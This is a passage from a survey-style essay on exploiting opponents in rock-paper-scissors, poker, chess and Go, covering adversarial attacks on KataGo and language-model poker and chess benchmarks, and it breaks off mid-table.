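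Equilibrium play earns nothing here, while Greenberg wins more than a quarter of a unit per throw and hardly loses to anyone in the field. It could still lose more to other opponents, because its worst loss was measured only against these 43. Lanctot and colleagues also trained new learners to beat each program in turn. Averaged over the 43 programs, the best of the new learners won 420 units per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the field.

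They also varied how much of the record a learner could use. One learner applied a form of regret matching during the match and kept separate running totals for each combination of throws in the last few rounds. There are nine combinations for one round and 81 for two.

| Recent rounds used | Average winnings | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 26 |
| One | 170 | 64 |
| Two | 174 | 122 |

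Running totals carry some information about the opponent even when the learner remembers no recent rounds. Adding the last round nearly tripled the winnings. Adding the round before it barely increased them further and nearly doubled the worst loss. Two rounds can go 81 ways, and a match provides only about twelve throws for each, so the learner has little evidence to act on. A better version kept one set of totals and added six simple suggestions, such as repeating the opponent's last throw or playing whatever beats it. It won 158 with a worst loss of only 18, so summarizing the record well was safer than remembering more rounds.

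Several standard reinforcement learners, trained only against copies of themselves and with a memory of up to ten rounds, never averaged more than 18. A program that faces no weak opponents in training gets little reward for learning to exploit them.

### Iocaine Powder's second guesses

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won all 25 tournaments in the open part of the first contest (Boing Boing, 2002). It begins with several ways of predicting the opponent's next throw. One counts which throw the opponent has made most often. Others find earlier points where the preceding few throws were the same as the latest ones, and predict that the opponent will repeat the throw they made next.

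A clever opponent may expect this, so the program also considers second guesses. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* explains the steps. Suppose a method predicts rock:

1. The simple answer is paper.
2. If the opponent expects paper, they will throw scissors, so the answer is rock.
3. If the opponent expects rock, they will throw paper, so the answer is scissors.
4. If the opponent expects scissors, they will throw rock, and the answer is paper again.

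The chain of "I think that you think" could go on forever, but with only three possible throws it returns to its starting point after three steps. Each prediction method therefore gives three strategies. The opponent may be using the same method to predict Iocaine Powder, so the program also applies it to its own past throws and works out how an opponent would answer the prediction. This gives three more strategies in the same way, for a total of six per method.

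Before every throw, Iocaine Powder checks how each strategy would have done so far and uses the most successful one. One of its prediction methods is a random guess, so if an opponent anticipates all the others, the program can fall back on something close to equilibrium play. Greenberg extends the design with more ways of matching past play.

PopRL came close to these two programs, but unlike them it had the advantage of training against the same 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues scored it on. It also trained against another copy of itself. To measure how much training against the test opponents helps, they used a related learner. It won 220 per match when it had trained against the whole field, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs left out of its training, so it could still exploit unfamiliar programs, though much less well.

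A more recent study, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a language model write rock-paper-scissors programs and revise them after seeing the results. The best program combines 32 prediction methods and gives by far the most weight to those that have recently been right. It averaged 238, behind both contest winners, and was unusually good for a method whose final strategies averaged 168. Neither study found a program that beats the two contest winners on both scores.

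### Poker with the record shown and hidden

In poker, an equilibrium player already profits from many of its opponent's mistakes, so a record of the opponent's play adds less. Murgoci and colleagues measured how much it adds by letting a program read the record and then hiding it.

Their program, AlphaExploitem, turns each past hand into a list of its own actions, the opponent's actions and any cards shown. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, condenses each hand into a short list of numbers. A second transformer combines these into a summary of the session. The rest of the network takes this summary, along with the cards and betting of the current hand, and gives a probability for each action. The designers did not choose any statistics for it to track, such as how often the opponent bluffs, so it has to learn which facts matter.

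AlphaExploitem trained with PPO in sessions of 100 hands, against three groups of opponents:

- the strongest earlier versions of itself,
- a wider selection of older versions, which could read the record too,
- hand-written weak players, seven for Kuhn's game and eight for Leduc hold'em, including one that raises almost every time and one that nearly always folds.

The table gives its average winnings in chips per hand. The last column averages what a perfect best response would have won from each opponent.

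| Opponents | Record shown | Record hidden | Equilibrium play | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Against the new Leduc opponents, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play. Without the record of past hands, it did no better than equilibrium play, so its whole advantage came from that record. The record let it win a little under half of the available money that equilibrium play misses. Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, it still lost slightly at the end of its training.

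These opponents are extremely weak. A best response wins an average of 1.9 chips per hand from the new Leduc players, while a player who folded every hand would lose only the one-chip ante. The hand-written players also follow fixed rules and don't react to what AlphaExploitem does, though one of the new Kuhn players switches between two styles every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues add that suitable training opponents may be harder to write for Texas hold'em.

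Gains shrink when the opponents are closer to equilibrium. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes a similar program for Leduc hold'em and tests it on twelve opponents that make only frequency mistakes. These opponents follow the equilibrium strategy except where it mixes several actions, and there they use different probabilities, so any profit has to come from knowledge of the opponent.

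StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play, but the average drops to 0.04 without one wildly aggressive opponent. It did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve opponents. Its largest loss, 0.17 per hand, was to a player who calls somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who seldom folds. StratFormer lost 0.05 per hand against an equilibrium opponent.

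Recording more hands will not correct an opponent model that leaves out something important. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes an adaptive program that estimates what its opponent does after each sequence of bets, averaged over the opponent's possible cards. Against a near-equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em, the program's average result per hand was 0.16 lower in the second thousand hands than in the first. The model left out how the opponent's betting depended on its cards, and the best reply to that model was itself easy to exploit.

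### The price of exploitation

A player can limit the damage from a wrong model by believing it only in part. The standard method is the restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe it as a game with a secret draw at the start. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise the opponent is free to play as well as possible, knowing how the player is preparing. The player doesn't learn the result of the draw, and chooses the strategy x that maximises

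p × u(x, model) + (1 − p) × (min over y of u(x, y)).

When p is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is the best response to the model. If the model is the rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the solutions are as follows.

| Value of p | Rock, paper, scissors | Wins per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
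|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible profit at one third of the risk. Earning the remaining third of the profit means taking on the other two thirds of the risk.

Choosing between equilibrium play and the best response with equal probability is less profitable and riskier than the middle strategy. A player who does this throws rock one time in six, paper two times in three and scissors one time in six, which earns 1/8 and has an exploitability of 1/2. The restricted response does better because it never throws scissors, which loses to the model's frequent rocks, and throws rock often enough to discourage an opponent from switching to scissors.

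Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculated the same trade-off for Leduc hold'em. Against a player who calls far too often, the restricted response with p = 0.5 earned 46% of what a best response would gain and was only 6% as exploitable. The trade-off varied a good deal between opponents. Oddly, the riskiest strategy they found, which could lose 3 chips per hand, was the full best response to the mildest opponent. Against someone close to equilibrium, many actions earn nearly the same, and a best response always plays whichever earns slightly more.

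These figures assume that the model of the opponent is correct, but Li and Huang also built a program that has to learn the model. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action in twelve kinds of situation, and treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. It solves for a restricted response, calculates that strategy's exploitability exactly, and uses the strategy only if its exploitability is at most 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot push its average loss beyond that limit.

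Against 24 flawed players, the program was gaining 0.21 chips per hand by the end of 800-hand matches. A perfect best response would have gained 1.17, so by playing cautiously the program gave up more than four fifths of the possible profit. Caution helped against opponents who adapt. One opponent started with obvious mistakes, then switched to the best response once the program had begun to exploit them. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 for the same program without the limit.

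### Risking only what mistakes have paid for

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a different limit, which they call safe exploitation. The player keeps a running total of what they have gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that total. Each round, the player adds the average result of their own mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move, then subtracts the value of the game. Using the average keeps luck in the player's own random choices from affecting the total.

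In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the player never gets any money to start with, so suppose the rules also allow string, the fourth throw from earlier, which loses one unit to each of the others. The game is worth zero, and the player suspects that the opponent favors rock.

| Round | Balance | Player's mixture | Most it can lose | Opponent's throw | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Even | 0 | String | +1 |
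| 2 | 1 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 | Rock | +2/3 |
| 3 | 5/3 | All paper | 1 | Scissors | −1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 | Scissors | −1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 | Paper | −1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | Even | 0 | Rock | 0 |

The player's guess about the opponent turned out badly, but the balance never fell below zero. Over the six rounds the player did as well on average as an equilibrium player is guaranteed to do. An opponent could throw string to lure the player into taking risks, but could never win back more than they had lost on those throws.

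A player following the rule cannot exploit a pure frequency mistake until the opponent has also made a value mistake. Value mistakes are common in real poker, but the player often can't see them. If the second player in Kuhn's game folds to a bet, the hidden card might be a king, which would make the fold a bad mistake, or a jack, which would make it correct. A careful player has to assume it was the jack and add nothing to the account.

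### How many hands it takes

Winnings are a poor guide to whether an adjustment is working, and one winning evening after a change of strategy is almost no evidence that the change helped. Even after 120,000 hands, the result of Libratus's match had a margin of error of 7.7 bb/100. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so the margin would have been about 84 bb/100 over 1,000 hands and about 190 over 200 hands. Both are larger than the 75 bb/100 a player loses by folding every hand.

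Counting the opponent's actions is more efficient. After n observations of a choice that could go either way, the margin of error on its frequency is about 1/√n, so a hundred observations give the frequency to within ten percentage points. Collecting that many takes far more than a hundred hands. Even in Kuhn's game, if the first player bets as often as equilibrium allows, the second player faces a bet with a queen in only two of every nine hands. A hundred such decisions take about 450 hands, or 900 if the players alternate seats, and a player who folds a queen doesn't show it.

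Li and Huang's results show how quickly the number rises when a program insists on strong evidence. To confirm that a player takes some action 28% of the time, when equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, their program needs roughly 1,000 observations. It needs so many because it watches thirty frequencies at once, checks them repeatedly during the match, and ignores differences of less than ten percentage points. A match of 800 hands provides only tens of observations for each kind of situation. In Leduc hold'em, the program found something to exploit in this many of twelve players whose errors were small and spread over many decisions:

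| Hands played | Leduc hold'em | Leduc with five ranks instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 2,400 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 5,000 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

AlphaExploitem needed at most 100 hands, but its opponents made very large mistakes, and it had learned in training what kinds of mistakes to expect. As with the Bayesian methods, good prior knowledge can replace a lot of evidence.

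Texas hold'em has far more situations, so the rough number of hands needed depends on which habit the player wants to measure. In nearly every hand, the opponent has to decide whether to fold before the shared cards appear, so a hundred or so hands give a useful estimate of how often they do. If the opponent faces a large bet on the last round once in fifty hands, measuring the frequency of each response to within ten percentage points takes about 5,000 hands. Learning how the response varies with the opponent's cards would take several times more, even if every hand were shown. A few hundred hands are therefore enough to recognise a very loose or timid player but not to find the small errors of a good one.

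### Adaptive play in larger games

AlphaExploitem and StratFormer have only been tested on games about the size of Leduc hold'em. Caen and colleagues trained their model by showing it the exact best response to each opponent, which is impossible to calculate for Texas hold'em. They suggest estimating the best response or finding it by search.

Search programs that look only part of the way through a hand have usually assumed perfect play after that point, so they miss any mistakes the opponent will make later. Milec and colleagues fix this by building on Modicum's method, which lets the opponent choose among several strategies where the search stops. If the opponent is following the program's model of the opponent, they replace those strategies with the model's own. In experiments on poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes came late. However,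 the program starts with this model and doesn't have to learn it.

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) proposes a program for full no-limit hold'em that first learns equilibrium play and then shifts its strategy as it tracks each opponent's habits. The paper describes existing programs as either playing a pure equilibrium strategy or adjusting slowly.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation at full scale, with language models as the players. Each model receives a complete text record of the earlier hands in a 100-hand session. Both players' cards are revealed after every hand, including those that end in a fold, which removes one of the main obstacles to learning. The models play each set of deals twice, with the seats and cards exchanged, so that neither side benefits from better cards. Each pair plays 20,000 hands. The models are instructed to play close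 to equilibrium by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

### One field for both kinds of player

None of these experiments settles whether a good poker player should use the record of an opponent's play. AlphaExploitem and StratFormer played against fixed opponents and an equilibrium player. Pluribus showed that a program could win without adapting, but not how much more it might have won by adapting. A decisive experiment would have an adaptive program and an equilibrium program play the same opponents with the same deals, then compare their total winnings, including the results of hands the adaptive program played while it was still learning.

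Hennes and colleagues ran a small experiment in Leduc hold'em, with matches of 100 hands. They used three opponents that did not adapt: a player who always calls, one who folds whenever possible, and an equilibrium player. The adaptive programs written by their best method averaged 49 chips per match, compared with 40 for equilibrium play. They won far more from the caller (110 against 62) but less from the folder (42 against 57), and lost 4 to the equilibrium player.

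The outcome of a larger test would depend on the mix of opponents. StratFormer gains 0.106 big blinds per hand from the average flawed player and loses 0.05 to an equilibrium player, so it gains more than it loses if flawed players make up more than about a third of its opponents. Opponents who set traps could change this completely. Without its limit, Li and Huang's program lost 1.25 chips per hand, more than a perfect best response would win from their average flawed player.

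The field of opponents should therefore include weak players with fixed habits, strong players near equilibrium, learners that adjust throughout the match, and players that make deliberate mistakes and then change their play. The adaptive program should face some opponents of each kind that it didn't train against. The equilibrium program should face the same learners, in case it has weaknesses like PsOpti's. Sessions of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hands would show when using the record starts to win more than it loses, and whether that profit lasts once the opponents have adjusted. If it doesn't, the record is useful mainly against players who don't learn.

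If luck affected results as much as it did in Libratus's match, it would take about 280,000 hands to measure a difference of 5 bb/100 with a margin of error of 5 bb/100. Programs can play that many hands against one another, but four professionals needed 20 days to play fewer than half as many. Most of the human styles in such a field would therefore have to come from programs that imitate people.

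## Whether chess and Go agents can be exploited too

A perfect chess player could ignore an opponent's earlier games, but nobody plays perfect chess. People and programs often repeat their mistakes, and an opponent who has studied their games can steer towards the positions where they go wrong. So chess and poker may differ partly in degree, with a record of past play useful in any game the players haven't mastered. The opposing view is that the difference lies in the rules, because perfect play requires randomising in poker but not in chess.

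### Cycles among chess players

Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. If chess results were fully transitive, a player could rank styles from best to worst and use the best one against everybody. If there were cycles among styles, the best choice would depend on the opponent.

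Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of cycles depends on skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles. The top is narrow at both ends, among the worst and best strategies, and wide in the middle.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In the proof, each strategy begins by filling its own half of the board, and the order in which it places its stones encodes an identity number. The 180 points on each side allow more than 2^1000 such numbers. Once both numbers are known, each strategy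 looks up in a table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any set of results, including a cycle. Nobody plays Go this way, so the proof is weak evidence about real players.

Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games, creating about 1,000 programs of varying strength for most of them. In each game, they found the equilibrium mixture of the programs, set aside the programs it used as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest to form lower groups. A large group means that many styles counter one another. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, except in Blotto, where the groups kept growing. Blotto is a theoretical game in which players secretly divide their troops among battlefields. The Go tests used only a three-by-three board.

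Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in samples from over a billion human games on two websites. Both the size of the groups and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are. But each "player" in this analysis is a band of similar ratings, which averages over many people's styles. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the score that the ratings predict, and such scores cannot form a cycle. This alone would make cycles rarer at the extremes, where games are scarce. Neighbouring bands are also so evenly matched that chance can decide which one scores higher.

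In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) studied individual players and found that the cycles mostly disappeared. They used 4.7 million games among more than 40,000 people, nearly all of them strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. Smaller cycles could remain, because the method extracts only the largest pattern. Still, among strong chess players, overall skill seems to matter much more than how two players' styles match up.

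### A weak program that beats KataGo

If cycles fade as skill rises, superhuman programs should be hard to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by playing itself.

Researchers trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its preferred moves in any position, but could not inspect the network's internals. It used the results to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead, and it learned only from its own moves so that it wouldn't come to imitate KataGo. Training began against an early version of KataGo with no search and moved on to stronger ones.

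The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

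The table shows how often the second attacker won. A visit is one step of KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Running 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

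The attacker still loses to amateurs. It has learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes, not to play Go well, and a person can see that the ring is in danger and defend it. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. This cycle includes a superhuman program, although the spinning-top picture would lead us to expect such cycles only at much lower levels of skill.

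Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to copy the attack from records of the attacker's games alone. He then won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. He needed more knowledge of programs like KataGo than of that particular bot. Without further training, the original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

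### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used just 32 visits per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a similar version that used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. For the first, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new program around a transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

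| Defender | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used variations on the ring. Another attacker found a new weakness: the December 2023 version of KataGo would give away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of its games against that version when KataGo used 512 visits.

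In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, told livestream viewers that humans can beat the top Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said this works even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. His remark fits Pelrine's results but adds no match records.

These defenders don't learn between games, so an attacker can keep winning in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might instead update itself while its opponent searches for an exploit. Such a Go program would need a record of past games to guard against exploits, even though Go has no hidden information.

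### Preparing for one opponent

Strong chess players study an opponent's games before a match and choose openings that the opponent handles badly. This can work only because people have stable habits. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes "behavioral fingerprints", a player's tendencies in similar positions, beyond how good their moves are. A program with a separate model of each player can work out who played a set of games by checking which model best predicts the moves.

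Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, modelled individual champions by adapting Maia-2, a network that predicts how people of a given rating will move. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) aims to do the same for people with few recorded games, and treats about 2,500 games as a relatively rich history. Both projects measure how well a program imitates someone, not how many more games an opponent would win by using the model. Billings found that opponent modelling had done little for chess programs, so although players have real habits, it remains uncertain how much an opponent could gain from knowing them.

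A Go match in July 2026 shows both the use and the limits of preparation. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and said afterwards that KataGo's third move had made everything he had prepared useless (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). In the second game, he chose a long standard opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He also won the third (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

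Three handicap games can't show how much the preparation alone helped. But the first game suggests that being unpredictable has some value once players prepare for each other, even when both can see the whole board.

### What a perfect player could publish

The attacks on KataGo work only because KataGo plays wrong moves. With unlimited computing power, a chess player could use backward induction to find a flawless plan with one move for each position. Opponents could not exploit this plan even if the player published it.

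A poker player who never randomises can be exploited, however skilled they are. In Kuhn's game, the second player has two real decisions to make: whether to bluff with a jack after a check, and whether to call a bet with a queen. Without randomising, they have four possible plans. Against an opponent who knows the plan, three of them lose 1/6 of a chip per hand and the fourth loses 1/3. The equilibrium strategy, which randomises both decisions, wins 1/18, so a player who refuses to randomise is at least 2/9 of a chip per hand worse off. Players also have to randomise their moves in Fog of War chess.

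Repairing a weakness also works differently in the two kinds of game. A rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to scissors to beat paper starts losing to rock. In the nine rounds of training in Go, attackers kept finding new weaknesses, but each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, partly because its training data still included games from every earlier round. This was possible because the right answer to one attack in Go doesn't have to be the wrong answer to another.

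The reply applies only to a perfect player, which doesn't exist because nobody has solved chess. It also shows only that such a player is safe, not that it wins as often as it could. Suppose that chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe. A perfect plan then guarantees at least a draw, but in many positions several moves keep the draw, and one of them may set a trap that this opponent has fallen into before. A player who knows this can win a game that the published plan would only draw. A record of the opponent's past games can therefore be useful even to a perfect chess player, much as it is to an equilibrium player at poker.

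### Whether more search closes the gap

If the weaknesses of chess and Go programs are just errors, more search should reduce them. In Go it does, but slowly for the undefended KataGo, which still lost 72% of its games with 10 million visits per move. More search helped more after the nine rounds of training. One attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 visits and only 4% when it used 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% when the defender used 65,536. One attacker's win rate therefore gives only a minimum for a program's exploitability, and a low rate doesn't prove that the program is safe.

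There is less evidence that chess agents can be exploited. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained attackers against their own version of AlphaZero. In chess, the attacker could beat a version from early in training but not versions that had trained at least twice as long. The researchers suspect that the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions. In Go, their attacker succeeded however much AlphaZero searched, though more search made the exploit take longer to find. That exploit depended on how computers score unfinished positions, and human players would have counted the games as wins for AlphaZero.

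Extra search also makes poker programs harder to exploit if they use safe methods, so finding that exploitability falls in both games would not settle the disagreement. A sharper test would forbid randomising, so that each program always chose the action it rated highest. Researchers could give the programs more and more search and measure the results in games small enough to solve, such as chess endgames and Kuhn's poker. In any one endgame position, a program that never randomises either gets the result that perfect play guarantees or can be forced into a worse one. The chess measure would be the share of starting positions where a best response forces a worse result. With enough search that share should fall to zero, while the second player's exploitability in Kuhn's game can never fall below 2/9 of a chip. How fast the chess share falls would show how much this difference matters at the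 strength of real programs.

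## How language models play poker and chess

Nearly all the programs so far play only one game or one kind of game, and few keep a record of earlier hands. Language models learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and the same model can read a chess position, a poker hand or the written record of a whole session. If one such model could play both games well and use the record when it helped, the difference between chess and poker would matter much less in practice.

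### Five thousand hands against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had more than a dozen language models each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned through self-play and calculates a near-equilibrium strategy during each hand. It had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. The researchers work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training built around the program and so benefits from the program's reputation. Outside researchers can test their own agents against it.

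Luck could easily hide the differences between models over 5,000 hands, so the researchers adjusted the results with a method called AIVAT. It needs to know only one player's strategy, in this case GTO Wizard AI's, and makes three corrections:

- It replaces the hand the program actually held with an average over every hand it could have held, weighted by how likely its strategy was to bet that way with each.
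- For each card dealt, it subtracts how much better than average that card was for the model.
- It does the same for each action the program chose at random.

The last two corrections rely on estimates of how good each card or action was. Because these corrections average to zero over all possible outcomes, poor estimates make the score noisier but don't bias it. AIVAT reduces the margin of error to about a third, so reaching the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands.

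OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished its match ahead by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck added 23.5 through the particular hands its opponent held, 9.6 through the other cards and 13.8 through the opponent's random choices. Without that luck, GPT-5.4 would have lost 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result, bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
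| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning first | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Always folding | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who always folds. (Always folding loses less than 75 here because the opponent sometimes folds first.) OpenAI's models improved from that result to −16 in under three years. The top three models in the table are too close to rank. Reasoning before each action cut GPT-5.4's loss by more than two thirds, but each hand took nearly eight minutes and cost 38 cents.

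In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same program in May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. In mid-2026, GTO Wizard stated on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no language model had beaten the program. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate how well the best models now play.

### Misread cards and predictable play

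Some of the models' errors come from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, or the reverse. Two cards of the same suit are worth more because they are more likely to make a flush, which is five cards of one suit. GPT-4 made stranger mistakes. When the shared cards were a two, a six and three fives, it called them five of a kind and concluded that the players would probably tie.

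The models also randomise too little. When GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could therefore recognise that the second raise meant a strong hand, and fold. A first player in Kuhn's game who bets only kings has the same problem, because the second player can safely fold every queen.

Provost and colleagues think this happens because the models look for the most profitable action with the cards they hold instead of planning for their whole range. That approach cannot produce the right rate of bluffing with a jack in Kuhn's game, because the rate depends on how often the player bets kings.

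This predictability doesn't explain the models' losses, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. A player loses nothing against it by making frequency mistakes (choosing the wrong mix of equally good actions). GPT-5.3 lost its 16 bb/100 through actions that are worse than the alternatives even against equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues expect that the models are also highly exploitable, but their benchmark doesn't measure this. An opponent who studied a model's habits could win much more than GTO Wizard AI did.

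The benchmark doesn't measure how models use session history either. It treats every hand as independent, and the only habits the models could have discovered were those of a near-equilibrium player.

In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie criticises another benchmark for checking only whether a model's action is one that equilibrium play sometimes uses. A model that always bluffs where it should bluff one time in three would pass that check every time. The blogger instead tested models on one decision from the last betting round, measuring how much they lost to equilibrium play, how much to a best response, and how well they responded to a fixed strategy.

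Li and colleagues argue that language models have already learned the relevant poker concepts but often apply the wrong one. They wrote a program that classifies the current situation and gives the model only the matching advice from a library covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. It also limits the model to actions that look reasonable. The program reduced GPT-5.5's loss from 13.2 to 5.7 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. Both did better against GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. But much of this skill came from the poker experts who wrote the library after years of studying equilibrium play.

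*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also describes a gap between models' written reasoning and their actions. It proposes letting the model use an equilibrium solver.

### The same models at both games

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, which tests language models on several games. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that it was adding poker because real decisions, unlike moves in chess, are rarely made with perfect information. Kelly also announced three days of livestreamed matches that February. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analyze a much larger set of games, in which every pair of models played 20,000 hands of poker and 40 games of chess.

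In chess, a model receives the position and the moves so far as text, and must find a legal move without seeing a list of legal moves. It loses the game after four failed attempts in one turn. The chess ratings below are Elo ratings, with the weakest model set at zero.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
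| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |

A model's rank at chess is a poor predictor of its rank at poker. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, though ten models are too few to measure it well. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating but lost at poker because it played too timidly. When the dealer raised, it folded the big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

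Chess also tests whether a model can keep track of the board, so hidden information may not explain why models rank differently in chess and poker. DeepSeek V3.2 usually made more than five illegal or badly written moves per game, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than one every five games. Most of these errors came later in the game, when the position no longer resembled a familiar opening.

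Poker rankings also depend heavily on the opponents. Three of these models played in the GTO Wizard test too.

| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | Against other language models |
|---|---|---|
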